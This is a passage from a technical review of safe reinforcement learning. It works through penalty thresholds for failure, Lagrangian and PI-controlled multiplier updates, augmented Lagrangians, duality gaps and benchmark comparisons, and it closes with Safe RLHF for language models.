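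Adding a constant to every reward before failure lowers the threshold by that constant, since r_max − r_min doesn't change. If the rewards in the car example run from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold at γ = 0.99 falls from 0.83 to −0.17, so no penalty is needed. Receiving no reward after a crash is enough to deter it. Simulated walking tasks often include this constant as a bonus for staying upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks so that the reward wouldn't already encode the safety requirement.

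A version of the result also holds for an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. For each action, the model predicts a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. The agent gives each action a pessimistic value based on the worst state in its set. If the highest pessimistic value is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with that value is safe. In unfamiliar states, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

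### A single penalty at the moment of failure

Massiani and colleagues use a one-off penalty p instead. In their continuous-time version, a reward t seconds ahead counts for e^(−t/τ) of its full value, so a larger τ makes the agent more patient. Let T be the longest possible time from leaving the viability kernel (where failure is still avoidable) to failing, and R the highest reward per second outside the kernel. For each state in the kernel, there is a highest discounted reward that the agent can collect without ever failing. Let V_min be the lowest of these values. The threshold is

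p* = (Rτ − V_min)·e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

For every p above p*, all optimal controllers are safe, and they collect as much reward as any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which controllers are optimal.

The proof relies on a safe controller never incurring the penalty, so increasing p leaves the value of safe behaviour unchanged while the value of every state outside the kernel falls without limit. Once the highest value outside the kernel is below the lowest value inside it, no optimal controller leaves the kernel. The bound on T is essential because it prevents discounting from shrinking the penalty to nothing.

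The formula is the same as the per-step bound if V_min is r_min·τ and τ replaces 1/(1 − γ). In discrete time, Massiani and colleagues add a small term for the reward from the action that leaves the kernel. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps to failure, their threshold is about 177 instead of 173.

In the main example, a robot drives along a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2. If it drives over the edge, it falls for T seconds and breaks. The reward is deliberately misleading. The robot receives −1 per second on the shelf, 1 per second during the fall, and 0 at the far end, where it can stay. With τ = 1 and T = 1, driving from the edge to the far end takes 5 seconds and gives a discounted return of −0.993. Falling gives 0.632, and the penalty at the end of the fall is discounted to 0.368 of its full value. The threshold is therefore (0.993 + 0.632)/0.368, or about 4.4.

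If the fall lasts 5 seconds instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 295, because the robot collects more reward on the way down and discounting shrinks the penalty much further. A designer can avoid most of this increase by applying the penalty as soon as the robot crosses the edge, which lowers the thresholds to 1.6 for the short fall and 2.0 for the long one. Massiani and colleagues recommend this more generally. If one doomed state leads to another, they advise penalising the earlier one.

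Greater patience can lower or raise the threshold. For the 1-second fall, the threshold drops from about 4,400 at τ = 0.1 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. It rises because a more patient robot counts more of the negative reward on its way to the far end of the shelf.

The task reward also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or moves out of radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit at rest, any positive penalty was large enough. When the satellite instead received 1 whenever it was near the target position, whatever its speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because some of the rewarded states were ones in which it was already moving too fast to avoid failure. A third reward function, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, required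 a penalty of 136 because it lowered the value of some states from which failure was still avoidable. A designer can therefore reduce the necessary penalty by not giving reward in states where failure is unavoidable and not subtracting it in safe ones.

The continuous-time theorem doesn't cover systems with Lipschitz dynamics, in which a change of state changes the system's motion by at most a proportional amount. Suppose x drifts upwards at a rate equal to x, a controller can push it back at a rate of at most 1, and the system fails at x = 2. The controller can hold x at 1 but not at any higher value. It earns 1 per second while x is above 1 and nothing otherwise, and τ is 1. If x starts at 1 and the controller pushes back at a rate of 1 − δ, x reaches 2 after ln(1 + 1/δ) seconds. This time grows without limit as δ approaches 0, so there is no upper bound T on the time to failure.

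No penalty p is large enough in this example. The safe controller's total is 0, while the controller that lets x creep upwards has a positive total whenever δ is below 1/p. With a penalty of a million, a δ of 0.0000005 delays failure by 14.5 seconds and gives a total of 0.5. A real controller could hardly balance this precisely. Massiani and colleagues note that Lipschitz models often predict unbounded times to failure that don't match observation, and suggest approximating such a model with one that includes sudden changes. A model with finitely many states and actions always satisfies their assumption.

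### When chance can always cause a failure

Nangue Tasse and colleagues study agents that may fail by chance whatever they do. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and there is no discounting. They call their threshold the Minmax penalty and calculate it from two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end.
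- The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the starting state at which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, an agent that enters an unsafe state should receive a reward below both R_min and −(R_max − R_min)·D/C. Every optimal policy then has the lowest possible probability of failure.

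The bound is again the greatest possible gain divided by the smallest possible violation. An unsafe policy has some starting state from which its probability of failure is at least C higher than a safe policy's. Episodes last at most D steps on average, so if the range of task rewards includes zero, breaking the constraint can gain at most (R_max − R_min)·D. A penalty larger than (R_max − R_min)·D/C therefore outweighs any such gain.

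In the simplest example from *ROSARL*, an agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or a goal in two, and every step gives a reward of −1. Without randomness, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives −2. This is the exact threshold, because entering the unsafe state gives a higher return than reaching the goal only if its reward is above −2. If there is a probability p < 0.5 of an unintended move, C falls to 1 − 2p. At p = 0.45, C is 0.1, so the penalty must be ten times as large for the same D.

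*ROSARL* also states a converse, that if the reward for failure is above the Minmax value, the optimal policy is unsafe whatever the task rewards are. This is false as stated. A counterexample is an agent with a single choice between ending the episode safely, with a reward of 1, and ending it in failure. With task rewards between 0 and 1, both D and C are 1, so the Minmax value is −1. If the reward for failure is −0.5, which is above −1, the agent still chooses the safe ending. In this environment any negative reward for failure is enough to make the agent choose safety, even if the reward for the safe choice is 0.

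The definition of controllability also has a gap. If two routes to the goal both avoid all danger, the policies that follow them are equally safe from every state. C is then zero, and the formula has no finite value. Ignoring pairs of equally safe policies would fix this. In a deterministic environment, every remaining difference is 1, so C is 1, the value Nangue Tasse and colleagues assign to such environments.

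A later version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) replaces the exact threshold with a lower and an upper bound. It also states that estimating the threshold accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical method that avoids the calculation. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. The method needs no extra settings and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates values.

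The 2023 paper already used nearly the same rule. It leaves out the division by C, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty still grows because accidents lower the agent's value estimates. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the highest value is 1, and from the worst state the agent fails with probability q and otherwise earns nothing. If the current penalty is P, the worst state has a value of −qP, so the next penalty is 1 + qP. Repeated updates bring the penalty to 1/(1 − q), which is 2 for q = 0.5 and 10 for q = 0.9. If failure from the worst state is certain, the penalty keeps growing as long as the agent updates that state's value.

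In a deterministic environment, a designer can instead decide how long a detour is worth. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) set the penalty for passing through an undesirable region to a multiple of the penalty for one step. They interpret the multiple as the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid the region. If the step penalty is 0.1 and the multiple is 30, the penalty for passing through is 3, so the agent accepts a detour of 29 steps but not one of 31. They multiply again for worse outcomes, which gives a penalty of 90 for passing through a region that matters more and 2,700 for ending the episode in the wrong place. The multiple makes the trade-off explicit, but a designer who wants the agent to avoid a region however long the detour must set it higher than the number of extra steps in the longest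 useful detour.

### Noise and the smallest probability of failure

Noise can remove the threshold altogether. Suppose an agent passes a hazard with a margin m. Each unit of margin costs 1, and the probability of failure is e^(−m). With a penalty of c, the expected loss is

m + c·e^(−m).

The objective's slope with respect to the margin m is 1 − c·e^(−m), where c is the penalty. For any c above 1, the best margin is therefore ln c, which leaves a failure probability of 1/c. A penalty of 100 gives a margin of 4.6 and a failure probability of 1%, while a penalty of a million gives a margin of 13.8 and a failure probability of one in a million. No finite penalty brings the probability to zero, because reducing the margin slightly from m saves e^m per unit of added failure probability, and this ratio grows without limit as m increases.

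Suppose the agent can also cancel the trip, for a loss of 10 and no risk. With the best margin, the trip has an expected loss of ln c + 1, so the agent cancels once c is above e⁹, or about 8,100. The threshold is finite because a margin above 10 would add more loss than cancelling, so every trip that could still be worthwhile has a failure probability of at least e^(−10), and a large enough c makes that risk worse than cancelling.

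This reasoning generalises. Suppose one policy never fails, and every unsafe policy fails with probability at least q and collects at most G more reward than the safe one. An unsafe policy then loses at least cq in expected penalties and gains at most G, so any penalty c above G/q makes it worse than the safe policy. In the trip example, G = 10 and q = e^(−10), so a penalty of about 220,000 is sufficient, which is 27 times the true threshold.

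In a deterministic world, the assumption about time to failure has the same role as q. An agent that leaves the kernel is certain to fail within T seconds, so its failure has a discounted weight of at least e^(−T/τ). Dividing by this weight gives the factor e^(T/τ) in Massiani and colleagues' formula. In the work of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the controllability C has this role.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments, but its assumptions contradict each other. They call an action safe if the agent can follow it with a policy whose failure probability is below p, and assume that after any other action the agent fails within H steps with probability at least q. Their threshold has qγᴴ − p in the denominator, so qγᴴ must be larger than p. But they note that q can't be larger than p, which makes the denominator negative for every positive p.

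The argument works if safe actions carry a clearly lower risk of failure than other actions. Suppose the agent can avoid failure after a safe action, but fails within H steps of any other action with probability at least q. For rewards from 0 to 1, the per-step threshold is then 1/(qγᴴ) − 1 when q is small. With H = 100 and γ = 0.99, the threshold rises from 1.7 when failure is certain to about 272 when q is 1%.

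Massiani and colleagues expect that their result can be extended to noisy systems by using the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such state exists, they recommend limiting the probability of failure instead, but a fixed penalty doesn't reliably enforce such a limit.

### Rewards with unbounded errors

All of these thresholds depend on the highest reward the agent can receive. If a faulty sensor can report arbitrarily large rewards in an unsafe state, a large enough error will outweigh any fixed penalty. Capping the reward at a known value bounds the gain, so the designer can calculate the threshold from the cap. The designer must cap the task reward before subtracting the penalty, because capping the combined total may cancel part of the penalty.

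A designer may also penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy that behaves acceptably. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the agent takes, where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities of action a under the new policy and the reference. This penalty discourages actions that the reference policy rarely takes, but not always strongly enough to prevent them.

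Suppose that, with probability 1/t², the reference policy takes an action whose reward is too high by at least t. A new policy copies the reference, except that with probability ε it picks one of these actions. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most ε·log(t²), while the error adds at least εt to its expected reward. For t = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001, the divergence is less than 0.03 and the error adds at least 1,000. As t grows, εt eventually exceeds ε·log(t²) times any fixed penalty coefficient, so no coefficient prevents the agent from exploiting the errors through actions that may be worthless or harmful.

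Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t²) instead of 1/t², the divergence grows as εt² and the error as εt. With a penalty coefficient β, the net gain from exploiting errors this way is εt − βεt², which is at most ε/(4β).

### Policies that are still learning

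A penalty above the threshold also limits how often a nearly optimal policy fails. Suppose the penalty is p, the threshold is p*, and the policy's total is within δ of the optimum. By the same subtraction as for a solver that stops early, the policy's discounted probability of failure is at most δ/(p − p*). With p − p* = 1,000 and δ = 1, the bound is 0.1%. But discounting gives late failures less weight. If all failures come after 100 steps, the true probability can be 0.27% at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 0.9 the bound does not rule out a policy that always fails. In practice δ is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the value of the optimal policy.

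In their proof, Massiani and colleagues treat the values of safe and unsafe states as independent, but a neural network computes both from the same parameters, so lowering one value can change the other. They leave open whether any finite penalty is large enough in that case.

An agent that learns only from experience has to fail before it reaches a good policy. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards every new outcome. For example, the fraction might be 0.1, with a safe action worth −1 and an unsafe action whose estimate starts at 0. With a penalty of 1.1, just above the threshold, the agent must fail 23 times before it rates the unsafe action below the safe one. With a penalty of 5 it must fail three times, and with a penalty of 50 only once.

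A very large penalty can slow learning if failures also happen by accident. Suppose a useful action fails 1% of the time and has a reward of 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 50, its average value is −0.5, which is better than the alternative's −1. A single accident moves the agent's estimate of that value from 0 to −5, and the agent needs 16 accident-free tries to bring it back above −1. If the agent explores by taking a random one of four actions 10% of the time, it tries this action on only 2.5% of visits, so recovery takes about 640 visits. With a penalty of 5, the accident would have moved the estimate only to −0.5.

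Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simple grid. The agent starts next to a lava square and has to walk around a wall to reach a goal. It receives 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 at every step, and in the standard setting a random action replaces its chosen one 25% of the time. They compared lava penalties from 0 to 5, training Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 70 runs. Small penalties produced policies that ended episodes early by entering the lava, and large penalties lengthened training. The learned penalty gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and keeping training short.

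The experiment also shows that "safe" is a weak guarantee here. If the random action is one of four moves and replaces a quarter of the agent's choices, the agent has a 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, chance of slipping into the lava on its first step. If it replaces half of the choices, the chance is 12.5%. No penalty can lower these chances. As the randomness increased, the learned penalty grew, but the failure rate still rose.

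For a harder test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles within 1,000 steps, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO, a standard training algorithm, with a version that replaced the −1 with the learned penalty, and with two algorithms that constrain expected cost, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, both with a cost limit of zero. Over ten runs, TRPO and the constrained algorithms collected high rewards but kept colliding. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered rewards.

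The two TRPO versions differed only in the penalty, so a penalty of 1 was probably too small for this task. The constrained algorithms did no better with an explicit limit of zero. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, random actions had little effect on the learned-penalty agent's failure rate over five runs.

An agent with a learned model can make some of its mistakes in simulation. Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or, for one robot, without touching the ground with its head. The agent first collected data by acting randomly. It then repeatedly ran a real episode, refitted several models of the robot and trained its policy on imagined runs of ten steps, using a penalty recalculated from the rewards it had seen. Over five runs per task, it matched or exceeded the rewards of four safe learning algorithms that didn't use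 models, with a fraction of their violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth in reward.

The agent still failed during training, and the theorem for learned models doesn't cover the version Thomas and colleagues tested. The theorem requires the agent to judge each action by the worst prediction, but they averaged the predictions because using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. Imagined runs of ten steps also give a penalty threshold of only 0.11 at γ = 0.99 with rewards from 0 to 1, while the guarantee requires a threshold of 0.83 if the robot can take 60 steps to fail, as the car can. Longer runs would raise the penalty, but they would also give model errors more time to build up.

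## Adjusting the penalty during training with Lagrange multipliers

The threshold for a fixed penalty depends on quantities that are usually unknown. A Lagrangian method instead adjusts the coefficient of the weighted-sum penalty after every step, according to whether the current solution is safe. In the small problem, which minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the weighted sum has the right minimiser only when the coefficient equals the Lagrange multiplier, which is 2. The method therefore has to find that value as well as x.

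### The update on the small problem

Write λ for the current estimate of the multiplier, which usually starts at zero. Each step has two parts:

1. Take one gradient step on x to lower f(x) + λ·g(x), a sum called the Lagrangian.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α·g(x)), where α is a positive number called the dual step size.

If x breaks the constraint, g(x) is positive and λ rises. If g(x) is negative, λ falls, but never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. If α = 0, λ never changes and the method uses a fixed penalty.

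The table shows the small problem with a step size of 0.25 for x and a dual step size of 1, starting from x = 0. The two columns on the right use a damped update, explained below.

| Step | x, plain | λ, plain | x, damped | λ, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.625 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.531 | 1.656 | 1.188 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 1.352 | 2.008 | 1.125 | 1.938 |
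| 6 | 1.174 | 2.182 | 1.078 | 1.969 |
| 7 | 1.042 | 2.223 | 1.047 | 1.984 |
| 8 | 0.965 | 2.188 | 1.027 | 1.992 |

Under the plain update, λ is still zero when x reaches the limit, so x overshoots. By step 5 λ has reached the correct value, but x is still at 1.35, so λ keeps rising and x ends up below 1. Both then oscillate around their correct values, by less each time, and settle at x = 1 and λ = 2. The optimum is safe, but six iterates in a row exceed the limit on the way there. Starting λ at 2 doesn't prevent overshoot, because λ falls while x is still below the limit, and x later climbs to 1.18.

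A smaller dual step size removes the swings. Here any α below about 0.34 is small enough, but progress is slower. With α = 0.1 the remaining error eventually shrinks by only about 5% per step, compared with 29% at α = 1.

Setting λ to its best value at every step, rather than moving it gradually, makes the swings worse. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the λ that maximises it is zero when x is strictly within the limit and the largest permitted value when x breaks the limit. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response. They avoid it by using numerical search to maximise a different objective for λ, and report that their method kept the average cost within budget in all six test settings.

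### Damping the oscillations

The plain update makes λ a running total of past violations, less past slack. Engineers call this integral control, and it reacts late, because the total keeps growing for as long as there is any violation, even one that is shrinking fast. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms from standard control engineering. One is proportional to the current constraint value and the other to its rate of change. With only the proportional term added, the method is called PI control, and the update becomes

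λ ← max(0, λ + α·g(x) + ω·(g(x) − g(previous x))).

The new term raises λ while x is moving towards or past the limit and lowers it while x is moving back. In the small problem with ω = 1, λ halves its distance from 2 at every step and never passes it. This damping reduces the worst iterate from 1.625 to 1.25, but x now approaches the limit from the unsafe side, so every iterate after the first is slightly over the limit.

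Researchers have since tried more elaborate controllers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the agent's cost and compensates for them. It shows that the plain and PID updates are special cases of this controller. All of its tests were in simulation.

### The augmented Lagrangian

An older remedy, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell published separately in 1969, adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. For one inequality constraint, the augmented Lagrangian is

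f(x) + [max(0, λ + c·g(x))² − λ²] / (2c).

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is the gradient of f plus max(0, λ + c·g(x)) times the gradient of g. The penalty therefore has no effect once x has enough slack (g(x) ≤ −λ/c), whereas a weighted sum of f and g always favours more slack.

The classical method minimises this function over x, replaces λ with max(0, λ + c·g(x)), and repeats. In the small problem with c = 18, the successive minimisers are 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001, and λ becomes 1.8, 1.98 and 1.998. Three rounds reduce the violation to 0.001, while the curvature on the unsafe side stays at 20. A quadratic penalty alone needs a coefficient of 1,998 to reach the same violation.

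The quadratic term also helps when the problem is not convex. If c is large enough, every strict local solution that meets certain regularity conditions becomes a strict local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian. One example is the solution of the earlier cosine problem, which no fixed weighted sum can find.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian are closely related. Take an equality constraint h(x) = 0 and suppose that the solver makes one gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian between updates of λ. The gradient step uses λ only through the sum m = λ + c·h(x). When x moves to x′ and λ rises by α·h(x′), this sum changes by

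α·h(x′) + c·(h(x′) − h(x)),

which is the PI update with ω = c. With matching starting values, the two methods therefore produce the same iterates.

For inequality constraints, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian can produce different iterates because they apply max(0, ·) at different points. In the small problem with c = ω = 1 and α = 1, the second iterate is 1.25 under PI control and 1.5 under the augmented Lagrangian, though both sequences converge to 1. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, under standard conditions, the two methods converge locally to the same solutions, a guarantee PI control had lacked despite working well in practice. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues found the correct answer with PI control at every limit they tried, whereas the plain update oscillated or got stuck at an end of the range.

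A larger ω damps the oscillations more and lets the method reach more solutions, but it causes the same numerical trouble as a large quadratic penalty. In the small problem, with the step sizes above, the iterates no longer settle at the solution once ω exceeds 5.5. The smallest sufficient ω depends on the unknown solution, so a designer still has to tune ω.

The equivalence also requires exactly one gradient step between multiplier updates. With several steps, or a solver that uses curvature, PI control minimises the ordinary Lagrangian, which may have no minimum at the solution. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in those cases.

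### A multiplier that keeps growing

If no solution can satisfy a constraint, its multiplier never converges. Suppose a designer mistakenly requires x² + 1 ≤ 0. The left side is at least 1 for every x, so with α = 1 the multiplier rises by at least 1 at every step. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy, a warning that a fixed penalty does not give.

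The warning can be false if the dual step size is very small, because λ may still be approaching a finite value when training ends. It can also be false if the limit is zero on a cost that is never negative. The constraint function is then never below zero, so λ can't fall, even under a perfectly safe policy, and every accident raises it permanently. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set such a limit in their robot tests, so the Lagrangian method there could not lower a multiplier that had grown too large.

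### One step size instead of one coefficient

The designer has to choose the dual step size, so the method would gain little if this were as hard as choosing a penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier and 400 data points in two classes. They required the classifier's average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%, which reduces accuracy because only half the points belong to that class.

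They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed coefficients and as dual step sizes, and counted a run as on target if it ended within one percentage point of 70%. None of the fixed coefficients met the target, while 15 of the dual step sizes did. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy measured on the training data.

| Value | Probability, fixed coefficient | Accuracy | Probability, dual step size | Accuracy |
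|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

The five smallest dual step sizes failed, including zero, which means ignoring the constraint. With the four nonzero ones, the multiplier was still growing when training ended. Five of the 15 successful runs stopped slightly under the limit, between 69.93% and 69.99%, so a designer who can't accept that shortfall would need to set the limit a little higher.

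Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might well find a working coefficient between 1 and 2.15, probably close to 1.83, where the multiplier settled in almost all the successful runs. Their result shows that the penalty coefficient needs much more precise tuning than the dual step size, since any step size from about 0.002 to 100 worked. However, the problem was small and the solver used all the data at every step. Neural networks usually train on small random batches, which give noisy estimates of the violation, and the multiplier then follows the noise.

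Adjusting the penalty during training adds little computation. Over five runs each, the median time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) for the classifier and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) for a network with a limit on its active weights. Finding a suitable fixed coefficient for that limit took seven training runs, or almost an hour at 8.17 minutes each.

Ramirez and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that fixed penalties are simpler to program and fit existing training software, to which they reply that a Lagrangian method can keep most of the same software. Another is that moderate tuning of a fixed penalty often gives an acceptable result, but they argue that an acceptable trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement. They concede more to a third objection, that constrained problems are hard to solve, because training may oscillate or diverge and damping adds settings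 of its own. They argue that this calls for better constrained methods, since a fixed penalty faces the same noise and nonconvexity and adds the difficulty of choosing the coefficient. The reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that Lagrangian methods are easy to tune. On the cosine problem, the method needed a damping coefficient as well as a dual step size.

### When the right multiplier gives an unsafe policy

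Even the exact multiplier may not lead an agent to a safe policy. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action with no reward and a risky one with a reward of 1, after which it fails. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted risk is 0.1θ, so θ may be at most 0.1. (This counts the choice only once. If the agent chose again at every step, the limit on θ would be 1/11.)

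No penalty p for failing makes the best allowed policy, θ = 0.1, the only optimum. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so the agent's total is 0.1θ·(1 − 0.1p). If p is below 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and if p is above 10, it never does. If p is exactly 10, the total is zero for every θ, so θ = 0.1 is optimal, but so is every other policy, including one that fails every time.

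This problem arises when the risk limit is above zero. If the limit is zero and failure is avoidable, the agent doesn't need to mix actions, and any penalty above the threshold works.

This failure is compatible with zero duality gap, a well-known positive result. For each λ, let d(λ) be the highest value, over all policies, of the reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so d(λ) is at least the best safe reward. The duality gap is the lowest d(λ) minus the best safe reward. In the example, d(λ) is the larger of 0.01λ and 0.1 − 0.09λ. Its lowest value is 0.01, at λ = 1, which corresponds to a penalty of 10 after one step of discounting. The best safe reward is also 0.01, so the gap is zero. The multiplier therefore gives the correct optimal value but doesn't identify a policy that achieves it.

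*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is achieved by some policy, whose reward and costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The curve of best trade-offs therefore can't bend inward, as it does in the cosine problem. It can still have straight stretches, such as the two-action example, along which every policy has the same Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier.

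For neural networks, the duality gap is small if the network can closely imitate every policy. An error of ε in the action probabilities can change the visit frequencies by up to ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. The result also assumes that the environment has fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The gap in this example is positive in general, but zero if the bounds are equal.

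### What averaging recovers

If the multiplier updates continue in the two-action example, the agent alternates between always and never taking the risk. Each update raises λ by 0.09α after a risky policy and lowers it by 0.01α after a safe one, so one policy in ten must be risky for λ to stay near 1. The average risk is then exactly at the limit, although no single policy takes the risk with probability 0.1.

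Each update adds at least α·g to the multiplier λ, where α is the step size and g is the cost minus its limit. If λ starts at zero, the average of g over T updates is therefore at most λ/(αT). For example, if λ is 5 after 10,000 updates with α = 0.1, the average cost is at most 0.005 above the limit. A designer can save all the policies and pick one at random for each run, which keeps the expected cost near the limit. Most people keep only the last policy, which has no such guarantee.

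*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) lets the multiplier keep changing after training. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. A policy that picks each available move with probability one half is optimal. But if both multipliers are 1, every place is worth the same, so a policy that stays in one region forever scores equally well. With any other pair of multipliers, the first policy doesn't get the highest score.

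Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the multipliers as part of the agent's state. During training the agent learns a good policy for every combination of multipliers, and in operation it keeps updating them based on what it has done. If it visits a region too rarely, that region's multiplier rises until going there is the best choice. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability 1. The average reward is within αB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest difference between a constrained reward and its required level. The theorem assumes that some policy meets the limits with a margin, that rewards are bounded and that measurements are unbiased.

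This works for a patrol schedule, where a later visit can make up for a missed one, but not for a car approaching a wall, because being more careful afterwards cannot undo a crash.

In *Saute RL* (2022), the agent instead tracks its remaining cost budget, aiming to meet the budget in every run rather than on average. In one simulated driving task, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 16.65 during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. The budget-tracking agent had an average cost of 0.22 and zero cost in at least 99% of episodes, with slightly lower reward. These figures imply that its episodes with nonzero cost averaged at least 22.

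In its ideal form, the method gives a reward of minus infinity once the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a finite penalty instead, which makes it possible to bound both the lost reward and the total violation during learning. However, the agent is then no longer guaranteed to stay within the budget in every run.

### Comparisons in safe reinforcement learning

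Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, made Lagrangian methods a standard baseline. In their tests, simple penalty-based methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within the constraint. A year later, Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on the same tasks with PID control. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) also ranked Lagrangian methods generally the safest, followed by methods based on CPO, though on robot arms they struggled to earn reward.

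More recent evidence is less favourable to elaborate updates. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of setting the multiplier on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The three were a plain update, PI control, and a fixed multiplier chosen after a sweep of 25 values. Each task had two cost limits, giving 16 comparisons, each averaged over ten runs. The table shows how often the average cost at the end of training was within the limit.

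| Multiplier | Limits met, out of 16 | Largest excess over a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen by sweep | 9 | 27% |
| Plain update | 12 | 11% |
| PI control | 9 | 175% |

By this count the plain update was the most reliable, but it didn't always earn the most reward. Spoor and colleagues ranked the methods that met each limit by reward, and no method consistently came first, even on a single task. In one navigation task, PI control earned the most reward at a limit of 25 and stayed within every limit, while in another all three methods exceeded the limit of 25. PI control may have done worse because Spoor and colleagues used the same settings for every task. *Saute RL* had earlier found no significant difference between PID control and a plain update, even after considerable tuning.

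Results also varied widely between runs, so a method that meets a limit on average can produce individual policies that break it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. Designers who do this have to measure the finished policy, because the method doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

Spoor and colleagues also plotted the highest reward achieved at each level of cost. The steeper this curve, the more reward is lost by tightening the limit. In one task the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and flat beyond it. Comparing methods at one arbitrary limit can therefore favour one of them for reasons that don't apply at other limits, so they recommend testing each task at several.

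### Language models

Developers also use Lagrangian methods to fine-tune language models. Ramirez and colleagues cite Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) as an example of the approach at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, using a second model to predict their preferences. Safe RLHF uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm. It maximises expected helpfulness while keeping the expected harm score below a limit, and a multiplier adjusts the balance between the two during training.

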